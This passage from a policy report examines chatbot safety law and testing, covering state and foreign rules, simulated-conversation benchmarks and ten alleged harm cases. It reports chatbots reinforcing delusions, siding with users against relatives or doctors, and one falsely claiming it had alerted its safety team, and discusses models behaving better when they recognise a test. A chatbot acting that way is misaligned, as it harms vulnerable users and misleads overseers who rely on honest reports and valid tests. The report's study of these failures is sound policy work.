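The standard can improve as clinicians learn more, without a new vote in the legislature. But clinical practice developed for professionals who can see a patient, call a relative and follow up the next day, and little has been established for chatbots. An operator can also choose experts who approve of what it already does. Hawaii's law has a related but vaguer requirement that operators use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts.

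Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages instead of waiting until they know or have reason to know that a user is a minor. Georgia does too, but only where the check is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. The "commercially reasonable" standard lets a small company use a cheaper method, which may be less accurate. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, which could give operators more detail than the statute does. Colorado's law also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as health care providers, dietitians or lawyers.

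Tobey and colleagues found that several states require crisis protocols to cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence to others, in addition to suicide. Adam's Law and New York's signed list largely leave these out. A protocol covering violence might have applied to Stein-Erik Soelberg if he had voiced a threat, but the published chats contain none.

New York's 2025 companion law also protects adults. Its fines can reach $15,000 a day and help pay for suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. But the adult protections in these state laws are mostly notices, crisis referrals and limits on posing as a professional. None is designed for a chatbot that persuades a healthy man that he has broken the world's encryption, or one that writes a schedule for stopping epilepsy medication.

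### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The commission can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could support a report or later lawsuits, but the inquiry itself imposes no safety requirements.

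Members of Congress have proposed several standards. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. It would also create fines of up to $100,000 for offering chatbots that encourage suicide or draw minors into sexual conduct. The CHAT Act would instead let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law, which would settle one of the main disputes in the California cases against OpenAI.

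The SAFE BOTs Act in the House is milder. It would require AI notices, crisis information and break reminders for minors, but it would also override state laws on the same subjects. If it passed in that form, children in New York could lose more protection than they gained. None of these bills is known to have become law by early December 2026, and in late October ABC News described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

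Efforts in Congress to override state AI laws have so far failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump, by executive order, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so operators still have to comply unless a court rules otherwise.

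The order also called for a federal law to replace state AI rules, but said the proposal should not override child-safety laws. Laws protecting minors, such as New York's, are therefore politically safer than laws protecting adults. That gives states another reason to limit their rules to minors, although most of the first plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases were suing over harm to adults.

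### China, Australia and Europe

China has gone further than any American state in requiring human intervention. Its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and a final version took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user of any age explicitly spoke of suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users had to undergo a safety assessment.

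Having people take over conversations about suicide would be expensive but possible for the largest companies. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each needed 20 minutes with a trained person, the work would take 400,000 hours a week, or about 10,000 full-time staff. The loss of privacy may be harder to accept, because a company that must track every user's emotional state builds a very sensitive record. The Chinese draft also banned content that endangers national security. A democracy could copy the takeover rule without the political censorship, but it would still need strict limits on who can see the records.

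Australia restricts the content that chatbots can show children. Industry groups drafted online safety codes covering AI companions, and the eSafety Commissioner registered them in September 2025, making them enforceable. Since March 2026, services whose chatbots can produce sexual material or content promoting self-harm, suicide or disordered eating have had to keep it from children, in some cases by checking ages. Breaches can bring fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. These categories are much easier to recognize than flattery, but a chatbot could comply and still tell a lonely 13-year-old every night that nobody else understands her.

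Italy acted under existing privacy law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had no valid legal basis for using personal data and no effective age check, even though it claimed to exclude minors. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had injured anyone, so its case was far simpler than the Raines'. For the same reason, the fine set no standard for what a chatbot may tell its users.

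The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation after an injury, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. A European family would therefore not have to argue, as the Raines do, that a chatbot is a product. The directive also covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, so a person who became psychotic after using a defective chatbot could claim without a physical injury.

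The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include internal test results. The court must presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut that presumption. The rule is less generous to claimants than the presumption New York dropped, because they must first show that proof is excessively difficult, but it applies to adults as well as children.

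Harm from an older version will generally fall under the old rules, even if the family sues after December 9. A new model, or an update that substantially changes an existing one, can bring a chatbot under the new rules. The directive's introductory text states that information is not itself a product, so a company could argue that its chatbot worked properly and that the harm came from what its words conveyed. European courts would then have to separate the chatbot's design from the content of its replies, as Judge Conway tried to do in Florida.

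## How a chatbot's safety can be tested

The new laws in California, New York and Connecticut do not specify how often a chatbot may fail or how to count failures. Researchers have developed several ways to count them. Early tests used single questions about suicide, while newer ones use whole conversations, many with simulated users.

### Thirty questions and 9,000 answers

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI, Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues published a test of three chatbots in the journal *Psychiatric Services*. According to HealthDay (2025), they used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that the team put every question to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times each, and counted how many of the 9,000 responses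 answered the question directly.

ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots tested declined the very-high-risk ones. They were less consistent on questions between these extremes. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time.

Repeating each question was a good idea, because a chatbot can answer the same question safely one time and dangerously the next. Other researchers can reuse the questions, as *Beyond Simulations* does with a mental health chatbot called Ash and three GPT models. But the original researchers asked each question in a new chat, so their test could not detect safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. They also counted only direct answers, so a bare refusal scored the same as a reply that asked whether the user was safe.

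Anthropic's September 2026 tests of its Claude Fable 5.1 model suggest how much a single-message test can miss. Anthropic reports that 99.3% of the model's replies to single risky messages about suicide and self-harm were safe. The model behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of simulated multi-turn conversations, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because one bad reply is enough to fail a conversation. Both figures are for the model without a system prompt. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the scores rose to 100% and 94%.

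### How a simulated conversation works

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe its steps:

1. Clinicians approve profiles of 100 invented users. Each has an age, a personal history, a level of suicide risk and a tendency to reveal or conceal suicidal thoughts. Ten of the users are at no risk and serve as a control group.
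2. A language model plays each user in two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. It improvises, and it can leave if the chatbot stops being useful.
3. A second language model grades each conversation by answering up to 35 questions about specific mistakes, most of them yes or no. For each criterion it starts with the most serious mistake and stops at the first "yes".
4. The software counts how often the chatbot followed best practice, fell short without much danger, or created a high potential for harm.

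The five criteria are that the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive without reinforcing suicidal thoughts, and respects the limits of an AI, for example by not diagnosing anyone.

A user who hides suicidal thoughts might start with a question about insomnia, mention a breakup a few messages later, and write on the fifteenth turn that everyone would manage without her. To get top grades, the chatbot would have to respond to that remark by asking whether she is thinking of suicide and helping her reach a person.

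Other tests script the user more tightly. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, in which each scenario runs for 12 turns. Anthropic's experts describe a simulated user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model then writes messages that gradually push toward a harmful reply. A fixed script makes scores easier to compare because every chatbot gets the same messages, but a scripted user cannot calm down after a good reply or grow bolder after a bad one.

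### Whether the graders agree

A language model's grades are useful only if clinicians would give similar ones. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked this for an earlier version of VERA-MH, using 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians graded each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it.

The clinicians scored 0.77 for agreement with one another, where 1 is perfect. The main grading model scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.57 for the model that labeled the delusional chat logs. The narrow questions probably help. Belli and colleagues report that these questions made both clinicians and models more consistent.

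Even so, in 63 of the clinicians' 229 disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. The four grading models the researchers tried also missed 15% to 23% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. An auditor should therefore have clinicians read some of the conversations the grading model passed, as well as those it failed.

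The simulated users were less convincing than the graders. Clinicians rated the realism of their writing at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and some found them repetitive. The users were instructed how much to reveal about their suicidal thoughts, but they matched those instructions in only 37% of the clinicians' ratings. If users who should be guarded are too frank, a chatbot can pass without being tested on the hardest cases.

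### What the tests have found

Clinicians who rated Bentley and colleagues' 90 chatbot conversations recorded a failure to notice signs of risk in only 1.5% of their ratings. But in 53%, they recorded that the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. In 15%, the chatbot did not name a specific round-the-clock crisis service when the user needed one, and in 4% it gave information about suicide methods. Most state laws require a referral to a crisis service, but an inspector who checked only for referrals would miss the most common failure.

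Results on tests for delusions vary more from model to model. In Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points, while a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Psychosis-bench, from the following month, found that every model it tested tended to reinforce delusions.

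*DelusionEval*, from August 2026, tests newer models on real conversations. The researchers took 589 passages from the chats of 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. They gave each model a passage up to one of the user's messages and graded the model's reply. The table shows how often the replies contained three kinds of harmful behavior.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Relationship talk, such as romance | Facilitating harm |
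|---|---|---|---|
| Original chats, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4's scores show that a company can greatly reduce these behaviors, but newer models do not improve automatically, as Grok 4.20's scores show. Even GPT-5.4 discouraged violence or self-harm in only 63% of the replies that the researchers checked for such discouragement.

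The two GPT-4o rows show a weakness in the method. The researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so a second attempt would probably look better even if nothing had changed. The replay also leaves out any memory or system prompt the original chatbot had. For these reasons, the scores may understate the problem in real use. But they may overstate it for a newer model, which has to continue a conversation in which an older one had already behaved badly, and which might never have let the conversation get that far.

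When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Unless a standard specifies the length of test conversations, an operator could choose the length at which its chatbot does best.

### What a perfect score proves

A regulator might want a chatbot to have no dangerous failures in a large test. Suppose an operator runs 30,000 independent conversations with simulated suicidal users and finds none. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean result would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. The operator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 100 failures in a million real conversations of the same kind.

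Dividing three by the number of clean conversations gives a quick estimate of this limit. Belli and colleagues recommend 200 conversations for each chatbot. If all 200 were clean, the test would rule out only failure rates above 1.5%, or 15,000 in a million. To show a rate below one in a million, an operator would need 3 million clean conversations.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the limit after 30,000 clean conversations rises to about 1 in 8,000. A bigger problem is that the conversations may not be independent. An operator that reached 30,000 by running each of 100 profiles 300 times would learn a lot about those 100 invented people but very little about anyone else. In the worst case, if each profile always gave the same result, the operator would have only 100 independent results and could rule out only failure rates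 above 3%.

A test that requires a perfect score would also fail some good products by bad luck. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A larger test that permits a few failures is fairer. If the test used 100,000 conversations and allowed up to four failures, that chatbot would pass more than 99% of the time, while one that fails once in 10,000 would pass only 3% of the time.

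Tests of this size are affordable if the conversations are short. Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one chatbot costs about $220, or roughly $1.10 per conversation, so 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000. But the model has to process the whole conversation again for each reply, so a conversation ten times as long can cost up to 100 times as much. 30,000 conversations of 300 turns could therefore cost up to about $3.3 million. OpenAI could easily pay this, but a small company might not be able to. A regulator could require fewer long conversations from small companies, though the results would be less certain.

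### Why most alarms would be false

An operator that wants to warn someone about a user in danger also needs a way to detect such users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 0.15% of users are at risk, the share OpenAI estimated for signs of suicidal planning, then a million users include 1,500 at risk. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so only about 12% of its 11,335 alarms are correct.

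That is accurate enough for asking a user directly about suicide or displaying a crisis line, but not for calling parents, because about seven out of eight calls would be mistaken.

Human review can make notifying parents workable. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and mistakenly confirmed 5% of the false ones, they would pass on 1,215 correct alarms and about 500 false ones for every million users, so 71% of the calls to parents would be justified. But the reviewers would have to read more than 11,000 cases, and the system would still miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk.

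Repeated alarms on one account help identify users at risk, but less than they seem to. If a second alarm were independent of the first, it would raise the chance that the user was at risk from 12% to 92%. But a teenager writing a tragic novel may trigger the detector every night for the same reason. A person who read the conversation could quickly tell that teenager from one in danger.

Language models may not be ready to replace those reviewers. The review of suicide risk assessment describes a comparison of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with clinicians. Together, the models underrated the most urgent cases among veterans and overrated the least urgent. GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran. Newer models may do better, but an operator that relies on one should have to prove that it does.

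Reports to the police need even stronger evidence, because people planning an attack are much rarer. If 1 user in 100,000 is planning one, the same detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every nine correct ones. The law should therefore not require operators to report flags that a trained person has not reviewed.

### Training to the test

Spring Health used VERA-MH to test its own AI, which helps members prepare for their first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the AI first scored 76 out of 100. The results showed that it gave people too little support between detecting a risk and handing them over to a clinician. After the company improved this, the score rose to 82.

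Spring Health used the test well, because it found a weakness and fixed it. But the company also helped develop the test, ran it on its own product and advertises the result to employers and health plans. A regulator should not accept a score produced this way.

A developer can also raise its chatbot's score without making the chatbot safer. The 100 VERA-MH profiles are public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of conversations with the same invented people. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk, as well as the risk that a company could publish only its best results. Auditors could guard against both by running the test themselves with secret profiles and replacing those profiles after each round. The criteria can stay public, since developers need to know what good behavior is. If a chatbot scored 98% with the public profiles and 80% with equally difficult secret ones,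 the higher score would probably be a result of training on the public profiles.

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. *DelusionEval* acknowledges that the invented names in its transcripts, some with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat, might have revealed the test to the models. Similarly, American officials revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to control their emissions fully only during official tests. A chatbot could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it if its training rewarded good behavior mainly in conversations that looked like tests.

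Auditors should use ordinary accounts in the app that the public uses. Most automated tests connect to the model through an API, a channel for software developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between ChatGPT's behavior through the API and in the chat app. VERA-MH also uses the API. It does not account for pop-up warnings or handovers to human staff, so it could underrate a product whose best safeguards are outside the conversation. It also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. To test persistent memory, auditors would have to use the same accounts for weeks.

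### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the version that the auditors tested, and operators often change their chatbots. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt in its own app, a quick fix that another edit could undo just as quickly. Software companies that build products on these models would have to add similar instructions themselves.

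An outside tester may not know that a chatbot has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API connection twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behavior had completely reversed. A certificate should therefore name the model version, system prompt, filters and memory settings that the auditors tested, and the operator should have to report any change to them.

Repeating the full test after every small edit would be excessive and might discourage operators from making urgent fixes. A regulator could instead require a short automated test after each change, a full test for each new model, and occasional unannounced checks. Adam's Law leaves most of this to the operator's own risk assessment.

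Even the short test must be large enough to detect a decline. In Anthropic's app, Fable 5 handled 100% of the simulated suicide and self-harm conversations appropriately, and Fable 5.1 handled 94%, with a margin of error of seven points. The newer model may be slightly worse, or the difference may be due to chance. To reliably detect a fall from 94% to 90%, testers would need about 700 conversations per version, which would cost about $800 at VERA-MH's prices.

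### What incident reports add

Test designers can look only for failures they have thought of. VERA-MH covers suicide, and the other conversation tests described here concentrate on delusions and self-harm. None of them would have caught a chatbot providing a schedule for stopping epilepsy medication, or ChatGPT's alleged false assurance to Allan Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI's safety team. Operators learn about such failures from users, families and journalists, and a standard could require them to report serious ones to a regulator. American drug makers must already report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days.

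A useful report would contain the full conversation, the version of the chatbot, any filter scores with their dates, and what the operator did. Testers could then replay the conversation up to the dangerous reply several hundred times and see how the current version responds. Replaying Bowen Wan's questions about lamotrigine, for example, would test OpenAI's reported claim that its newer models do better.

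Incident reports, like those the Human Line Project collects, cannot show how common a failure is. To estimate that, inspectors need a random sample of real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* examines 20,000 real conversations. If inspectors found no failures in a random sample of that size, they could rule out a failure rate above about 1.5 in 10,000.

Privacy makes the longest conversations the hardest to sample. For *DelusionEval*, software removed names and other identifying details from the passages, and eight researchers checked the results by hand. This worked for passages of up to 20 messages, but the team decided it could not reliably anonymize longer ones and did not release them. Inspectors studying a conversation of several thousand messages may have to read it on the operator's secure systems, without taking a copy.

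## What the cases share and whether they justify binding rules

The table below lists ten users from youngest to oldest, including most of those whose cases have shaped the debate. Many details come from complaints that no court has tested. The column on what the company could have known covers anything in the chats or the company's records, even if no employee read it.

| User and age | Product | Alleged failure | What the company could have known | Safeguard that might have mattered |
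|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Character.AI | Kept returning to suicide during role-play | His age and suicidal thoughts | Age check; crisis protocol that uses earlier messages |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | Helped schedule posts for after his death | The stated purpose of the posts | Handover to a person |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | Discouraged him from confiding in his mother | His age; 377 flagged messages | Human review after repeated flags |
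| Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18 | ChatGPT | OpenAI banned the account without telling the police | The violent content that led to the ban | Rule on reporting credible threats |
| Man who died of an overdose, 19 | ChatGPT | Advised him on drug use | Years of questions about drugs | Firm warnings about dangerous combinations |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | ChatGPT | Wrote a schedule for stopping epilepsy medication | At least 158 concerns about the reduction | Referral to her doctor instead of a schedule |
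| Allan Brooks, 48 | ChatGPT | Confirmed a false discovery | More than 50 requests for a reality check | Second opinion from a model without the chat history |
| Scott Winters, 55 | ChatGPT | Did not send him to a hospital | Five weeks of worrying symptoms | Tests for missed emergencies |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | ChatGPT | Made his mother part of a conspiracy | Months of talk about the conspiracy | Tests for delusional replies in long chats |
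| Man with bromide poisoning, 60 | ChatGPT | May have suggested bromide without a health warning | Unknown, because his doctors never saw the chat | Asking what the substance was for |

In nine of the ten cases, the chats allegedly contained warning signs before the harm. Some of these signs would have been easy to count. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen’s ChatGPT-assisted death*, 67% of Adam's conversations included mental health themes by March 2025.

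In at least five cases, those of Adam, Wan, Brooks, Winters and Soelberg, the chatbot allegedly sided with the user against relatives, doctors or other people who might have prevented the harm. A safety test could check for this behavior whether the conversation is about suicide, mathematics or epilepsy.

The cases differ in which safeguard might have helped. A crisis line might have helped Adam, but Winters needed an ambulance. Four of the seven users who died were adults, as was Suzanne Adams, yet most of the new rules protect only minors. The crisis protocols that do cover adults mainly concern suicide, but none of the seven adult cases above centers on an alleged failure to handle suicide risk.

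Lawyers and journalists selected most of these cases, so the features the cases share may not be typical. Nine of the ten users were on ChatGPT. That share is high partly because ChatGPT has so many users, and lawyers also have a reason to sue a company that can pay.

Critics dispute every step of the argument for binding standards. Supporters argue that chatbots can foreseeably cause serious harm and that operators can reduce it at reasonable cost. They say operators will not do enough voluntarily, because agreeable chatbots keep users and a company can withdraw any protection it volunteers. They also argue that lawsuits come too late to provide the missing protection, but that lawmakers can write requirements that would.

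### Whether companies could foresee the harm

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, finds little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across whole populations, but growing evidence of a correlation. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warns of moral panic and compares fears of chatbot "addiction" with earlier fears about television and video games.

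Nobody has measured how often chatbots cause serious harm, but a company can foresee a kind of harm without knowing how often it occurs. A ladder maker who learns that a rung can snap does not need a national study of falls before fixing it. OpenAI clearly expected that some users would be suicidal, since it had trained its models to respond to them.

OpenAI also had some warning about medication. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI and other companies a letter listing harmful chats that parents had reported. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents, according to *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that paralleled Adam's Law. Wan died two months after the letter. The example did not necessarily involve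 ChatGPT, but any operator could have tested for the danger it described.

Outsiders have found failures with modest effort. The HEAT Initiative, a child-safety group, tested Character.AI for 50 hours using child accounts. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026) cites the tests as confirmation that the problem was not limited to a few children. An operator could run the same tests before release.

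Ambrose's position is more moderate than the warning about panic suggests. The report says that recent suicides and shootings "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations" to protect children. The dispute is therefore mostly about which rules would work.

### What compliance costs and who can afford it

American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, told California's legislature that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would impose disproportionate costs on small companies. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce added that audits under European law are expensive and lead immediately to more audits.

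The start-ups have a point because much of the cost is fixed. If an assessment and an audit cost $500,000 a year, an operator with 100,000 users would pay $5 per user, while one with 100 million would pay half a cent. These requirements could drive small companies out of the market and leave users with fewer choices. They could also protect the largest operators from competition.

Cost is a weak excuse for the largest operators not to run such tests. A test of 30,000 very long conversations might cost up to about $3.3 million. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026), so the test would cost at most about $4 for every million dollars of that valuation.

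Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies without exempting dangerous products. Many start-ups build on a large developer's model, so they could reuse the developer's test results and test only what they add, such as a persona or persistent memory. Fathom, an organization that wanted changes to the California bill, proposed matching the requirements to each system's risks. That approach is better than the audit exemption in Adam's Law, which depends on a company's revenue.

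Age checks also create a privacy risk. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that the checks could give small companies another valuable data set for targeting advertisements, and that some might be tempted to sell access to it. A law that requires age checks should therefore require companies to delete the data, as New York's does.

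Ambrose also objects to the differences between state laws. New York and California have different rules on what a chatbot may retain about a suicidal child, so an operator may have to maintain two versions of a safeguard, one of which is probably less effective.

A good federal standard would solve this. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, which includes the SAFE BOTs Act's chatbot rules, according to Ambrose. But a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would save companies money and leave users less protected. Until Congress passes something better, states could agree on a common test and accept one another's audits.

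### Why agreeable chatbots sell

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more eager to use a model again, and concluded that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". The 42 attorneys general asked companies to separate decisions about model safety from decisions about revenue, and to judge executives partly on safety results.

Ambrose cites the same study but draws the opposite conclusion. If users prefer affirming language, a ban would take away much of what they want from a chatbot. People also disagree about what counts as sycophancy, since "please" and "thank you" may seem polite to one user and fawning to another. Ambrose would let parents adjust how much their children's chatbots flatter them. He also cites Anthropic's finding that only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic.

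Sycophancy is hard to define, which is a good reason not to regulate manners. But Winters needed a chatbot that told him to go to the hospital, and it could have done so kindly. Even at the 9% rate, a person who received 20 answers a day would get almost two sycophantic ones.

Users' preference for flattery strengthens the case for a common rule. If people choose a flattering product even when its advice is bad, a company that is the only one to remove the flattery risks losing customers to a rival that keeps it. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after paying users missed its warmth. A rule that binds every operator removes the risk of losing customers by acting first.

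Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, days before news broke of a 42-state investigation. The Next Web expects the company to disclose the investigation to investors. OpenAI's newer models do much better on tests for delusional replies. But a little-known operator with little money has less to lose from a scandal, so it is the least likely to improve without a rule.

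### Promises a company can take back

The parents of the 19-year-old who died of an overdose allege that OpenAI dropped a safeguard. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, their complaint includes a screenshot of ChatGPT refusing to answer questions about recreational drugs before GPT-4o's launch. They say OpenAI then adopted written rules directing the model to "inform - not influence" and to avoid sounding "judgmental". OpenAI acknowledged in the same rules that information alone can influence people.

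The company may have meant well by the change. Some people will take drugs whatever a chatbot says, and accurate information can keep them safer than a refusal. But the company did not have to show anyone outside it that the new approach was safe before applying it to millions of people.

Defenders of voluntary measures reply that companies can improve them faster than a legislature can amend a law. According to the California committee, Snap, Meta, Google and xAI had all added protections for young users by April 2026. Ambrose objects that one federal bill would only require time and memory limits that most platforms already have.

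If most platforms already have a protection, requiring it adds little burden for them and mainly affects those that do not. A stronger objection is that the technology changes quickly, so a statute that prescribes one technique may be out of date within a year. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by setting the result they want, such as a maximum rate of dangerous replies, and letting operators decide how to achieve it.

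### Waiting for the courts

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that American consumer protection grew out of tested case law, not "reactionary moral legislation", and notes that the earliest chatbot cases are still under way. The Chamber of Commerce coalition similarly asked California to learn from SB 243 before passing more rules.

Lawsuits have already led to changes without a verdict, such as Character.AI's age ban and OpenAI's parental controls. Juries can also impose large costs. The Next Web reports that in March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California awarded a combined $381 million against Meta and Google over harm to young social media users.

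But case law develops only if courts decide cases. Garcia settled almost two years after Sewell's death, and the Raines still had no known trial date more than 15 months after they sued. Lawmakers will learn little from SB 243 either, because the yearly reports it requires will mainly contain counts of crisis referrals.

Some plaintiffs are asking for safety standards. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines want mandatory age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes a call for OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until scientific testing and independent oversight show it is safe. If a court granted these requests, it would be writing rules for one company based on one family's experience.

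Lawsuits and safety standards coexist for other products. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, compares chatbots to cribs and car seats. Both products must meet federal standards, and parents can still sue over a defective one.

### Requirements an inspector can check

Some proposals are too vague. Brookings' *Why AI companies need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes a "duty of loyalty" that would bar chatbots from creating emotional dependence. Ambrose replies that such language invites frivolous lawsuits and could lead companies to block helpful material on suicide or eating disorders. The Chamber's coalition says the phrase "psychological and emotional harm to a reasonable child" is nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much.

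Child advocates think the rules are too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the California bill to cover substantial as well as severe harm, and to deal more directly with chatbots that pose as trusted friends. It also wanted risk assessments to consider whether a model might recognize a test and cheat. Consumer Attorneys of California wanted operators to reduce any risk to child safety, including risks that their own assessments missed. This last request matters most, because otherwise a company that did a less thorough assessment would have fewer risks to correct.

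More specific requirements could satisfy some people on both sides. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to refer anyone who wants to stop an anti-seizure drug to the prescriber. It could also set how many test conversations to run, how long they must be, and how often the chatbot may fail. An inspector could then check compliance without having to define emotional harm.

Opponents accept some specific rules. American Innovators Network supports safeguards against suicidal thoughts and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Ambrose praises a Utah law on mental-health chatbots that calls for testing to ensure that a chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is demanding because someone must first measure the risk of ordinary therapy. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require independent audits and child safety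 by design.

### Whether rules would cut people off from help

Ambrose says that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that cost and stigma keep others from getting care. A chatbot is free, private and available at any hour. If a rule takes it away, many people will have nobody to talk to or will use a worse chatbot, rather than see a therapist.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that after Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography, some people used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location, while others moved to sites that ignored the law. Reason says that VPN use in Britain rose by up to 1,400% after similar rules took effect. A 15-year-old who gets around a chatbot ban may similarly end up on a foreign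 companion app with no crisis protocol.

Parental monitoring can also drive children away. Ambrose criticizes a bill that would make companies collect logs of children's chats, because some young people use chatbots to discuss their sexuality or health in private. A gay teenager with hostile parents may be safer if nobody at home can read those conversations.

These arguments are strong against bans, universal identity checks and routine access to chat logs, but much weaker against a rule that chatbots must answer dangerous questions well, because that rule would improve the chatbot without taking it away from the person using it.

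A badly designed test could still reduce access. Suppose testers pose as 1,000 people with symptoms, of whom 100 need urgent care. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency room misses none of the 100 but gives bad advice to the other 900. If the test counts only missed emergencies, that chatbot gets a perfect score. A good test would also penalize needless referrals and refusals that offer no help, so an operator could not pass by making its product useless.

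### Three options for the same cases

Lawmakers could rely on liability law, require disclosure and parental controls, or require operators to pass tests that independent auditors check. The table compares how each approach has worked or might have worked.

| Case | Liability alone | Disclosure and parental controls | Tested standards with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Settlement without a verdict | An alert might have reached his parents | A test of long role-play might have exposed the danger |
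| Adam Raine | No known trial date | An alert might have helped if his parents had linked an account | A test of long chats would probably have exposed GPT-4o's weakness |
| Allan Brooks | Suit pending | Little benefit, since he knew it was a machine | A test for delusional replies might have caught the problem |
| Bowen Wan and Scott Winters | Possible damages if they or their families prove causation | Little benefit beyond a medical disclaimer | Useful only if the test covered medical advice |
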